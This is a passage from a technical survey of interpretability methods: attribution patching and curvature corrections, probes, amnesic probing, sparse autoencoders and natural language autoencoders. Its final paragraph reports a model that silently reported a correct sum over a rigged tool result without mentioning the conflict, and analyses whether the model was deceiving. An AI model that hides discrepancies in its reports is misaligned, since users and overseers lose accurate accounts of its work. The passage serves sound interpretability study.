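This case differs from a single saturated attention weight, because a weight near 0.5 is on the steepest part of its own curve. The softmax correction in AtP\* doesn't help with a key, since the exact effect of changing one key is also tiny. It can help with a query, because a new query may lower both scores at once.

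The low score for a key is correct if the question is what happens when only that key changes. But the two positions work like an OR gate, which fires if either input does, so Edin and colleagues want a score that reflects the effect of changing both.

Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), leaves the forward pass alone and changes three things in the backward pass:

- It recomputes the softmax with all the scores divided by 2 and takes the gradient of that flatter version. Positions with little weight gain some, so differences between their g and the others' count for more.
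- It holds the scaling in layer normalization constant. Normalization divides a vector by the spread of its entries, so removing one component's contribution can shrink the spread and enlarge what the other components contributed.
- It halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. With an input of 3, a query weight of 4 and a key weight of 5, the score is 12 × 15 = 180. Setting the input to zero removes 180, but the gradient of 120 times the input of 3 gives 360.

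GIM then scores edges with the edge attribution patching formula. In the example with two matching positions, the flatter softmax raises the gradient for each high score from 0.0017 to about 0.0095. The estimate for lowering both scores rises from 0.033 to 0.19, which is much better but still far below 0.983.

Edin and colleagues measured how common compensation is by taking the most important 1% of attention weights and looking for cases where at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal values of g. They found such cases in every input, on average 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. The count depends on their thresholds, but compensation is clearly not rare. On Llama 3.2 1B with a fact-checking dataset, removing the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the summed effects of removing each one separately.

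They also ran GIM on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Its main score, CPR, is the area under a curve that shows how much of the original logit difference remains as researchers keep more of the network's top-ranked parts. A random ranking scores about 0.25, and scores can exceed 1 because a partial network can have a larger logit difference in favour of the right answer than the full network. Averaged over four models and several tasks, edge attribution patching scored 0.93, a version with integrated gradients scored 1.56, and GIM scored 2.13. On arithmetic with Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were 0.55, 0.99 and 1.09.

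The softmax change seems to account for only a small part of GIM's advantage. Edin and colleagues tested each change by leaving it out, scoring the words of a prompt because this takes less compute. One measure was how much the model's prediction weakened after they removed the top-scored words. With Gemma 2 2B on yes-or-no questions, the full method scored 0.59. Leaving out the halving reduced this to 0.09 and leaving out the constant normalization reduced it to 0.37, but restoring the ordinary softmax gradient reduced it only to 0.53. The ordinary softmax gradient did just as well with Llama 3.2 3B and very slightly better with Qwen 2.5 1.5B. On a second measure, which keeps only the top-scored words, the softmax change slightly improved results for all five models on this dataset.

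### Integrated gradients and the arithmetic comparison

Integrated gradients can handle all three causes, depending on the path. If only one component changes along the path, the averaged gradient, multiplied by the change, gives the exact effect of patching that component, given enough steps. In the saturated head, the average slope between scores of 8 and −2 is 0.088, and multiplying it by −10 gives the true change of −0.88. This also leaves no estimation error for cancellation to magnify. To handle compensation, the path must change the matching positions together. If both high scores go from 5 to −5 at the same time, each receives 0.49, half of the joint effect, whereas a score that changes alone receives 0.003, as in exact patching.

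Arora and colleagues compared integrated gradients with input times gradient, their name for the attribution patching formula with the sign reversed. They tested both methods on Llama 3.1 8B, using subject–verb agreement tasks and four arithmetic tasks (addition and calculations with months, weekdays and hours). The table gives CPR on the arithmetic tasks, first with whole attention heads and MLP blocks as components, then with single MLP neurons.

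| Task | Input × gradient, whole components | Integrated gradients, whole components | Random, whole components | Input × gradient, neurons | Integrated gradients, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.14 | 1.20 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Months | 0.14 | 1.08 | 0.18 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| Weekdays | 0.14 | 1.15 | 0.18 | 1.60 | 1.41 |
| Hours | 0.14 | 0.91 | 0.17 | 1.11 | 1.06 |

When ranking whole components, input times gradient does slightly worse than a random ranking. On the original benchmark tasks, Arora and colleagues found that the rankings from weak gradient methods differed from their own mainly in the MLP blocks, not in the attention heads, so the results don't point to saturated attention as the cause. They mention softmax saturation only as Edin and colleagues' explanation. The failure does not affect every task, since input times gradient (1.10 to 1.26) and integrated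 gradients (1.10 to 1.27) were almost level on the agreement tasks.

Scores with the wrong sign may be part of the problem. In a ranking by signed score, a component whose gradient has vanished should land near the middle, while one with a large score of the wrong sign lands at the bottom. On the benchmark's own addition task, input times gradient scored 0.26, but a separate entry for attribution patching scored 0.95. Kramár and colleagues' version of attribution patching averages absolute values, so the sign of the estimate doesn't matter. If Arora and colleagues used that version, many of the important components had large gradient-based scores with the wrong sign. AtP\* also scored 0.95, so its corrections brought no improvement here, although the softmax correction has little to correct when the components are whole heads.

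For single neurons, the gap in CPR disappears. But CPR gives most of its weight to large circuits. On a second measure that Arora and colleagues report, which gives more weight to small circuits, integrated gradients scored 0.49 to 0.55 on the four arithmetic tasks, while input times gradient scored 0.27 to 0.38. A researcher looking for the few neurons that matter most would still do better with integrated gradients.

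The accuracy of integrated gradients also depends on the number of steps. Across the original benchmark tasks with whole components, input times gradient averaged 0.46, while integrated gradients averaged 0.82 with five steps, 1.30 with ten and 1.29 with thirty. On one task with Qwen 2.5 0.5B, going from five steps to ten raised the score from 0.25, no better than random, to 1.37. GIM averaged 1.31 in the same comparison with one backward pass per example, so it matched ten-step integrated gradients with about a tenth of the computation. AttnLRP, which also modifies the backward pass but keeps the ordinary softmax gradient, averaged 1.32. This is further evidence that GIM does not work well because it corrects for softmax compensation.

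### Low-gradient components in small models

*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) reports that removing components with low gradients can harm a model's accuracy on unfamiliar data. However, Ye measured how steeply the loss changes with a component's weights, a gradient researchers often use to decide what to prune, rather than how the output changes with the component's activations. The models were also very small, with four layers and 20 components. Ye trained them to reverse or sort sequences of three to seven numbers, then tested them on sequences of eight to eleven.

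The gradient and ablation rankings agreed fairly well on reversal, with a correlation of 0.72, but on sorting the correlation was only 0.27. Ye then identified components that ranked much lower by gradient than by ablation, as well as components that ranked much higher, and removed the top two of each kind.

| Components removed | Change in accuracy, reversal | Change in accuracy, sorting |
|---|---|---|
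| Gradient rank much lower than ablation rank | −36.4 points | −13.9 points |
| Gradient rank much higher than ablation rank | −10.1 points | −25.4 points |

Removing the components with high ablation ranks did a lot of damage on reversal, but this is not surprising, because Ye used ablation to choose them. On sorting, removing the components whose gradient ranks were supposedly too high did more harm on average, although the results varied a lot between training runs.

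A further test on sorting helps to explain this. Removing the supposedly overrated components one at a time lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 points, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8. Ye describes this as 14 times the damage that the individual results predict, but that figure uses the average loss for one component, and using the sum of the separate losses would give a smaller factor. Ye concludes that gradients overvalue redundant components. But the model depended heavily on these components as a group, so it is at least as reasonable to conclude that the high gradient rankings were correct and that removing the components one at a time made them look unimportant.

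## How far a linear estimate holds as the intervention grows

Saturation, cancellation and compensation each have their own remedy. A Taylor expansion describes the error of a linear estimate whatever its cause, provided the output varies smoothly between the old activation and the new one. Let x be the activation, δ the change that patching would make to it, and g the gradient of the output F at x. Then:

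F(x + δ) − F(x) = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The first term on the right is the attribution patching estimate. The second term is half the curvature of F along the change, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. Doubling δ doubles the estimate but quadruples the second term. If the curvature changes by at most L per unit of distance from x, the remainder is at most L‖δ‖³/6, where ‖δ‖ is the length of the change, so doubling δ multiplies this bound by eight.

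In the three-unit network, unit a has a value of 4, a slope of 0.00067 and a second derivative of −0.00134. The table compares the estimates with the true change in F as the intervention grows.

| New value of a | First-order estimate | With the curvature term | True change in F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9 | −0.000067 | −0.000074 | −0.000074 |
| 3 | −0.0007 | −0.0013 | −0.0021 |
| 2 | −0.0013 | −0.0040 | −0.0177 |
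| 0 | −0.0027 | −0.0134 | −0.4997 |

For the smallest change, the linear estimate is 10% too small, and adding the curvature term corrects nearly all of the error. When a goes to zero, the estimate is 186 times too small, and the curvature term hardly helps because it is also computed at a = 4, where the sigmoid is nearly flat. The bound on the remainder doesn't help here either, because it is about 1.24 and a sigmoid can't change by more than 1.

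### Checks against exact patching

Syed and colleagues compared their edge scores with exact patching on a small model that completes Python documentation strings, and found weak agreement (R² = 0.27). The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, from which they concluded that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. That conclusion doesn't follow if the line is an ordinary least-squares fit, because the slope of such a line is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads. The correlation here is √0.27, or 0.52, so the estimated and true effects must have had almost the same spread, and the weak correlation alone would explain a slope near one half.

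Some individual edges had estimates that were far too large. For the most extreme one, Syed and colleagues moved the activation gradually from its original value to its replacement. The logit difference followed a concave curve to a slightly higher value, while a straight line with the initial slope ended much too high. A concave curve lies below its tangent, so the tangent overestimates a rise and underestimates the size of a fall. Unit a is also on a concave stretch, but its output falls, so its estimate is too small. The other poor fits they show all involve edges from the embeddings, and they suspect that a blend of two embeddings is an abnormal input for the model.

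Accuracy also varies a lot between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested attribution patching on two models that control robots from camera images and a written instruction. The researchers altered the instruction, for example by swapping "left" and "right", and patched the attention output of selected layers. The correlation between estimated and exact effects was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 in π0.5. In several layers of π0.5, the estimated effects of swapping directions were close to zero or slightly positive, while the exact effects were clearly negative.

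The choice of output measure may be part of the cause. The study used the squared error between predicted and target movements, and the gradient of a squared error shrinks to zero as the prediction approaches the target. The internal representations of π0.5 changed little under most of the altered instructions, so its predictions may have stayed close to the target, where the gradient is near zero. KL divergence causes the same problem in language models.

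### Adding the curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compute the missing curvature term and add it to the estimate:

corrected estimate = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

This requires only the product of the Hessian and δ, called a Hessian-vector product, rather than the full Hessian. A first backward pass gives the gradient g. A second backward pass, through the calculation of the dot product of g and δ, gives Hδ. On Pythia-410M, the whole procedure took 2.8 times as long as attribution patching.

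When the change is large, a single correction can overshoot or fall far short. The multi-step version divides δ into K equal steps. At each step it sets the activation to the value reached so far, reruns the later layers, computes a new slope and curvature, and adds their contribution to the total. The remainder at each step is at most 1/K³ of the original bound, so the bound on the total remainder over K steps is smaller by a factor of K².

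For unit a, five steps of 0.8 contribute −0.001, −0.005, −0.023, −0.105 and −0.342, for a total of −0.476, compared with a true change of −0.500. Without the curvature terms, the same five slopes give −0.300, which matches the five-step integrated gradients result. Nearly all the effect comes from the last two steps, where the path leaves the plateau.

Taking a single gradient halfway along the change also removes the curvature term. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that this leaves only a third-order error when a patch replaces the whole activation, and they checked the proof by computer using Lean. For unit a, the slope at 2 gives an estimate of −0.141, much closer than −0.013. But each component would need its own forward and backward pass with its activation set to the midpoint, whereas patching it exactly needs only a forward pass.

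### A score for unreliable estimates

Zhang and Wang also use the curvature term as a warning. Their reliability score compares its size with that of the estimate:

reliability score = |½ δᵀHδ| / |g · δ|

A score near 0 means the curve is nearly straight at the start of the change. At a score of 1, the curvature term is as large as the estimate, so adding it could double the estimate or cancel it. For unit a, the score is 0.0107 / 0.0027, or about 4. This is high enough to show that the linear estimate fails, though adding the curvature term alone can't correct it. The score also greatly understates the error, which is 185 times the estimate.

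The score works on unit a because the slope and curvature of a sigmoid shrink together, so their ratio hardly changes along the plateau. On the flat part of a ReLU, both are exactly zero. Zhang and Wang treat the score as infinite whenever the estimate is zero, which would flag a saturated ReLU but also unit c, which isn't connected to anything.

In a test on 3,600 estimates for attention heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a score threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all the estimates, and only 36% of those flagged were wrong by that much, so the flagged estimates are candidates to check.

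Zhang and Wang recommend scoring every component and correcting only the flagged ones. They report that on GPT-2 this achieved 97% of the improvement with 28% of the compute. The 28% excludes the compute used to calculate the scores. Each score already contains the curvature term, so once every component has been scored, a researcher can correct every estimate by adding that term. Flagging saves compute only if the next step is more demanding than addition, such as a multi-step correction or an exact patch.

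### Where the curvature comes from

According to Zhang and Wang, most of the error comes from the layers after the patched component, and the component's own nonlinearity matters little. This is true of unit a, since the sigmoid comes after it, and it must also be true of attention heads patched at their outputs, which have no activation function of their own. Tanyel and Ayvaz found related evidence when they patched along learned directions in the residual stream. Some patches had larger effects than a first-order analysis allowed, and in those cases holding the later attention weights fixed removed 85% of the effect.

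The evidence for MLP neurons is much weaker. Zhang and Wang patched each neuron's input z, before its activation function f, and compared the curvature of the whole network with the curvature of f. The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, with a correlation of only 0.04 between the two. Correcting the estimates with the curvature of f alone gave errors above 750%. But if h = f(z) is the neuron's output, the chain rule gives:

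∂²F/∂z² = f″(z) × ∂F/∂h + f′(z)² × ∂²F/∂h²

The neuron's own curvature, f″(z), affects the output only after it is multiplied by the slope of the later layers, ∂F/∂h. The local correction, as Zhang and Wang write it, omits this slope, so it would fail even if the later layers were linear.

Another of their results suggests that much of the error comes from f. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35% for estimates made at a neuron's input and 4% for estimates made at its output. Patching either one has the same actual effect, because the new input produces the new output, but only the estimate at the input approximates f as linear. For neurons of this kind, estimating at the output removes most of the error without a Hessian.

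Linear estimates are also more accurate when the intervention is small. A single SAE feature usually changes the residual stream only slightly. Zhang and Wang estimated the effects of about 2,500 features in each of two layers of GPT-2, and the linear estimates had a correlation of at least 0.9996 with the exact effects. Adding the curvature term reduced the remaining average error by 81% to 86%. The expansion assumes smoothness, so it doesn't cover abrupt changes in which features a dictionary selects.

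### Results for attention heads

The main experiments study attention heads on three kinds of task. In the name task, the model completes sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John, and the second prompt swaps a name. In the year task, it must complete a range of years with a later year. In the third task, it recalls facts. The table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The last two columns show integrated gradients, applied to one head at a time, and GIM, the modified backward pass that corrects for interactions.

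| Task and model | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 54.7 |
| Names, Pythia-410M | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 34.1 |
| Names, Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run | 30.6 |
| Years, GPT-2 | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 | 41.4 |
| Facts, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.6 | 35.8 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 63.3 |
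| Facts, Gemma-2-2B | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 77.7 |
| Facts, Pythia-410M | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 | 75.1 |

On the name task with GPT-2 and Llama, five steps remove more than four fifths of the error. With Pythia-410M, a single curvature correction more than doubles the error. Zhang and Wang explain that the name swap changes the activations too much for an expansion around the starting point to be accurate, so the curvature term overshoots. Using five steps with Pythia-410M reduces the error to 18%, slightly below its level before the correction.

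The multi-step correction barely improves the estimates for factual recall, where errors after five steps range from 32% to 64% across the five models tested. This is surprising because both the correction and integrated gradients for a single head should approach the exact effect as the steps get smaller. For the three models in the table, the two methods agree to within about half a percentage point, but both are far from the measured effect. Two such different approximations would be unlikely to agree so closely if the problem were too few steps, so something other than curvature probably accounts for most of the remaining error. One possibility is that the gradient calculation and the patching experiment did not change exactly the same activations.

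In GPT-2, attention head L4H11 (layer 4, head 11) detects repeated words and belongs to the known circuit for the name task. Its true effect is 0.765, the seventh largest of the model's 144 heads, but attribution patching estimates 0.174 and ranks it 27th. A researcher who kept only the top 20 heads would lose it. Its reliability score is 1.32, well above the threshold of 0.3. One correction raises the estimate to 0.404, which is little more than half the true effect but enough to rank the head 12th. When all heads are corrected, the top 20 by estimate are the same as the top 20 by exact patching.

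In the table, GIM was significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of the 13 combinations of model and task. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that this may not be a fair test, because GIM is meant to find a set of connections that preserves the model's behaviour. Edin and colleagues likewise present it as a method for circuit localization and feature attribution. GIM gives credit to interchangeable components, and that credit counts as an error when estimates are compared with the effect of patching one head.

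How the methods compare also depends on which heads are tested. In a smaller test on Pythia-410M that covered heads in general, GIM reduced the error from 4.4% to 2.6%, AtP\* to 2.9%, and one curvature correction to 1.0%. Zhang and Wang also ran their method on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, where GIM had done well. With five steps, their method beat integrated gradients in five of six settings on CPR, which measures how much behaviour the top-ranked parts preserve. They did not include GIM in that comparison, so it is still unclear whether their method or GIM finds better circuits.

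### Using a few exact measurements

Zhang and Wang present the curvature correction as practical for models with 8 billion parameters, where they estimate that integrated gradients for single heads would take about 25 GPU-days per task. Exact patching is the more relevant comparison. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so patching each one separately takes 1,024 forward passes per prompt, while ten-step integrated gradients takes 10,240 forward and backward passes. Zhang and Wang also needed the exact effects to calculate the errors in their table.

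Zhang and colleagues, a team that includes both researchers, later timed the correction and exact patching on Gemma-2-9B. On the name task, a five-step correction of 256 neurons took 169 seconds per layer, while exact patching of all 14,336 neurons took 125 seconds. On factual recall, exact patching took 53 seconds. In a separate measurement on a Qwen model, one Hessian-vector product took about as long as 15 exact patches. The products ran one at a time while the patches ran in batches, so a better implementation might narrow the gap.

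Zhang and Wang describe a way to batch the correction by computing one Hessian-vector product for all heads and reading each head's correction from its own entries. But if every head's change goes into the product, each head's entries also include its interactions with the other heads, which are not part of its isolated effect. Zhang and colleagues found these interactions to be large. In Qwen3-8B on the name task, with all 1,152 heads included, the median ratio of the combined size of a head's interactions to the curvature due to that head alone was 77.

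Their newer method, Guided-AP, uses exact patches to learn how the estimates go wrong. For a single prompt and a layer of neurons, it works as follows:

1. Compute the attribution patching estimate for every neuron.
2. Sort the neurons by the size of the estimate, divide them into eight equal groups, and patch 64 neurons drawn evenly from the groups.
3. Add the median error of those 64 estimates to the estimate of every neuron that has no exact measurement.
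4. Patch the 192 remaining neurons with the largest estimates, and use the exact results for all 256 patched neurons.

The shift in step 3 works when most errors have the same sign. On Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same time patching only the neurons with the largest estimates. The sample has to represent typical neurons. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates, the shift nearly doubled the error on the name task. Both approaches found the ten largest effects almost perfectly, so the gain is in how accurately Guided-AP estimates effect sizes. Total error on the name task was already low, and Guided-AP reduced it from 1.3% to 1.0% of the summed effects.

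For an analysis of many prompts, Guided-AP learns a separate correction for each component. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements of attention heads across 50 prompts, then added each measured head's average error to its average estimate on 100 new prompts. On factual recall, this reduced the error of the average effects by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models. On the name task, it increased the error by 52% in one of them, Qwen2.5-7B. They chose the heads to measure on each prompt by the size of the estimates, so a head's measured errors could come mostly from prompts where its estimate was unusually large. Where the corrections help, Zhang and colleagues project that they make up for the compute they require after roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts. For an analysis of 100 prompts, exact patching of the heads with the largest estimates was a better use of the same compute in every setting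 they tested.

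## What probes and sparse dictionary features show

Gradients and patching can show that an attention head matters for an output, but not what information it carries. In the name task, an important head might carry a name, the name's position in the sentence, or the fact that a name has already appeared. Researchers look for this information with probes, sparse dictionaries and, most recently, language models that describe activations in words.

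### How a linear probe works

To train a probe, a researcher runs the model on labelled texts, saves the activation h at a chosen layer and position for each text, and fits a classifier that predicts the label from h. The model's own weights stay fixed. For a yes-or-no property, the classifier is usually logistic regression:

probability of yes = sigmoid(w · h + b)

Training adjusts the vector w and the constant b until the probability is high for texts labelled "yes" and low for the rest. With more than two labels, each label has its own vector and constant, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The researcher then measures accuracy on texts held back from training and compares it with the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

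High accuracy shows that a weighted sum of the activation's entries separates the labels on texts like these, but not that the model ever computes that sum. Low accuracy is also hard to interpret. If the label depends on whether two entries have the same sign, a linear probe can stay at chance even though a later layer could easily compute the answer.

### Control tasks

A probe can also score well by learning the task itself. Most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can identify the word can memorise its tag. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving each word a random tag, the same one wherever the word occurs, and training the same kind of probe to predict the random tags. They define:

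selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 reduced accuracy on random tags to 80.6% and left accuracy on real tags almost unchanged.

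The control also changed how ELMo's two layers compared. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe can memorise more easily from the first layer because word identity is easier to read there.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that a probe that predicts random tags may still be using information in the activations, because the activations encode which word is present and the random tag depends only on the word. The paper's own probing method had the lowest selectivity, which contradicted the paper's other results. Barez and colleagues conclude more modestly that low selectivity leaves open what the probe relied on.

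A different control shuffles the labels between whole sequences, so knowing the word no longer helps the probe. *Refit the Probe* (2026) did this for models trained on artificial tasks, such as tracking whether a count is odd or even. On that task, probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at chance, while those trained on the real labels were at least 99.97% accurate.

### Removing the information

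None of these controls shows whether the model uses the information. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by removing the information and observing what happened to the output:

1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Remove the probe's directions from every activation. For one direction w of length 1, this replaces h with h − (w · h)w.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no probe beats guessing the most common label.
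4. Feed the cleaned activations to the rest of the model and measure its accuracy.

The repetition matters because a property usually lies along many directions. *Refit the Probe* states in its subtitle that ablating a single direction does not test necessity.

Elazar and colleagues applied the method to the final layer of BERT, a model that predicts words from the context on both sides. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table shows results when the word to predict was visible in the input. BERT's accuracy in this setting was about 94% before any removal.

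| Property removed | Directions removed (of 768) | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of guessing | BERT's accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
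| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe identified the starts of phrases far more accurately than guessing, but removing that information did not lower BERT's accuracy. The probe for named entities was only 7 points more accurate than guessing, yet removing that information lowered BERT's accuracy by 11 points, compared with 1 point when random directions were removed. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much the output depends on a property.

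Elazar and colleagues also conclude that grammatical relations are important for predicting words, but their evidence for this is weak. Removing any 738 of the 768 directions destroys most of the activation, and removing as many random directions did nearly as much damage. When the researchers gave BERT back the true grammatical relations and retrained its output layer, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so the procedure had also removed other information.

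The result for phrases also depends on the setting. When BERT had to predict a hidden word, removing information about where phrases end lowered its accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%.

Mean projection and LEACE are newer, more precise removal methods. Mean projection removes the differences between the classes' average activations, while LEACE changes the activations as little as possible while making the property impossible to predict linearly. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that removing random directions did more damage than the repeated-probe procedure in two out of three cases, but never did more damage than mean projection or LEACE.

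### Predicting activations from properties

A probe trained to detect one property may instead detect another that is correlated with it. To address this, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reverse the prediction. Their encoding probe uses linear regression to predict the activation from known properties of the input. They then leave out one group of properties, refit the regression, and measure how much the unexplained share of the activation's variance rises. If word identity already accounts for everything that grammatical category could explain, leaving out grammatical category does not change that share.

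In wav2vec2, a speech model, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. But leaving speech sounds out of the encoding probe raised the unexplained share of the variance more than leaving out the speaker did. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to recognise speakers, ordinary probes could still recover speech sounds from its top layers, although speech sounds explained almost none of the variance there. In BERT, leaving out either syntax or vocabulary made the encoding probe's predictions worse, so the syntactic information is more than a by-product of which words are present.

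The encoding probe still only observes the activations, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge. It also measures how much of the variance in the activations a property explains, so a property that explains little of it scores low even if the output depends heavily on that property.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes can find only properties that a researcher has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder learns its features without labels, by compressing an activation x into a few coefficients and rebuilding it from them:

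f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder, W_enc, computes one coefficient for each feature. A selection rule then sets most of the coefficients to zero. In the oldest version the rule is the ReLU in the first formula, and the training loss keeps the remaining coefficients small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fⱼ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total size of the coefficients, so raising λ leaves fewer features active. TopK, a newer selection rule, keeps only the k largest coefficients and needs no such penalty. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its coefficient and adds up the results. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) gave their dictionary for GPT-2 four times as many features as the activation has entries, and let 64 be active at once.

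The difference x − x̂ is the part of the activation that the features don't capture. Researchers who trace circuits through features often treat it as an extra component, although nobody can interpret it.

Training produces unlabelled feature directions. To label one, a researcher collects the texts that activate it most strongly and asks a language model what they have in common. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether such labels help. They had one model describe the eight features that best separated the classes in a task, and another rank the descriptions by relevance. For detecting the phrase "living room", the top-ranked label was "mentions of living rooms", and the lowest-ranked concerned materials for scientific experiments. On this task and one other, a probe that used only the top-ranked feature worked better on altered texts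 than a probe that used all eight. The labels therefore carried some information, but a label of this kind only summarises when a feature is active, not what it does to the output.

### Splitting and absorption

A concept that has one feature in a small dictionary may have several in a larger one, which researchers call feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (2024) measured this on the first letters of words, using probes limited to k features. Raising k from one to two improved performance sharply for words starting with L, because the dictionary had divided that concept between two features, but made little difference for words starting with N.

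Absorption is harder to notice. A feature may seem to mean "starts with L" but stay off for a few words that start with L, because more specific features already include that information. Suppose that the activation for "lion" is the sum of a direction for "starts with L" and a direction for "lion", at right angles and each of length 1. Two separate features need coefficients of 1 and 1, which give a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A single feature that points midway between the two directions can rebuild the same activation with a coefficient of 1.41 and a penalty of 1.41λ, so training favours a "lion" feature that already contains "starts with L". Under TopK, the combined feature uses one of the k places instead of two.

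Removing the "starts with L" feature would then leave the concept intact for "lion", and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model didn't need the concept. Changing the dictionary's size doesn't solve the problem, since *A is for Absorption* found more absorption in wider and sparser dictionaries, which are otherwise attractive because their features tend to be more specific.

### Comparing dictionaries with plain probes

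Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether sparse dictionary features make better probes, using 113 yes-or-no classification datasets and Gemma-2-9B. For each dataset, they chose the features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. The features can't add information, because the encoder computes them from the same activation that a plain probe uses. But they hoped ready-made concepts would help when training data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, or when the test texts differed from the training texts.

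To make the comparison fair, they imagined a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on validation data. They tested whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the result. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes lowered average performance slightly. With scarce or unbalanced data, adding them made no meaningful improvement. For mislabelled data and altered texts, where validation data would mislead, they compared SAE probes directly with plain logistic regression, which did better on average.

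*Position* (2025) replies that such tests concern concepts the researcher already knows, while dictionaries are meant to discover unknown ones. This is a reasonable defence, since nobody can train a probe for a concept they haven't thought of. But Kantamneni and colleagues also tried tasks closer to discovery, such as finding spurious correlations and errors in datasets. Dictionaries at first seemed useful for these tasks, but simple methods without a dictionary gave similar results.

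Dictionaries may also be less necessary for tracing circuits than previously assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a circuit of about 200 MLP neurons could reproduce Llama 3.1 8B's subject–verb agreement almost perfectly, making it as compact as a circuit of SAE features. Neurons had looked worse in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons used the MLP block's output instead of the individual neurons inside it. The result depended on a gradient method with a modified backward pass; under integrated gradients, neurons did somewhat worse than SAE features.

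### Natural language autoencoders

The newest activation-based method replaces the dictionary with ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced it at Anthropic in May 2026. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. A verbalizer receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description of it, and a reconstructor turns the description back into an activation. Training works as follows:

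1. Make both models from copies of the model under study. Another model summarises snippets of text, with instructions to describe what a language model would be "thinking" about at the end of each snippet. Fine-tune the verbalizer to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse.
2. Have the verbalizer write several descriptions of a new activation, and reward each one according to how closely the reconstructor's result matches the original.
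3. Update the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting style, and update the reconstructor by ordinary regression.

The reconstructions explain 30% to 40% of the variance after the first step and 60% to 80% by the end. The reward does not require descriptions to be true or even readable. In early runs without the first step, some verbalizers began to produce garbled text while their reconstructions improved.

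Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions on questions with known answers, and scores rose during training, though sometimes only slightly (from 83% to 86% on a classification test for Claude Opus 4.6). They also edited descriptions to try to change the model's output. Given "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 normally ends the next line with "rabbit", and the description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made related edits, ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. About half of the new completions rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead. This is good evidence that the activation held a plan for the rhyme, although replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect.

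In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model was registering the discrepancy, not planning to deceive. Gradient attributions through SAE features supported the idea that the model already had the answer, showing that an "ends in 91" feature from before the tool call contributed more to the answer than the "ends in 92" feature from the tool's output.

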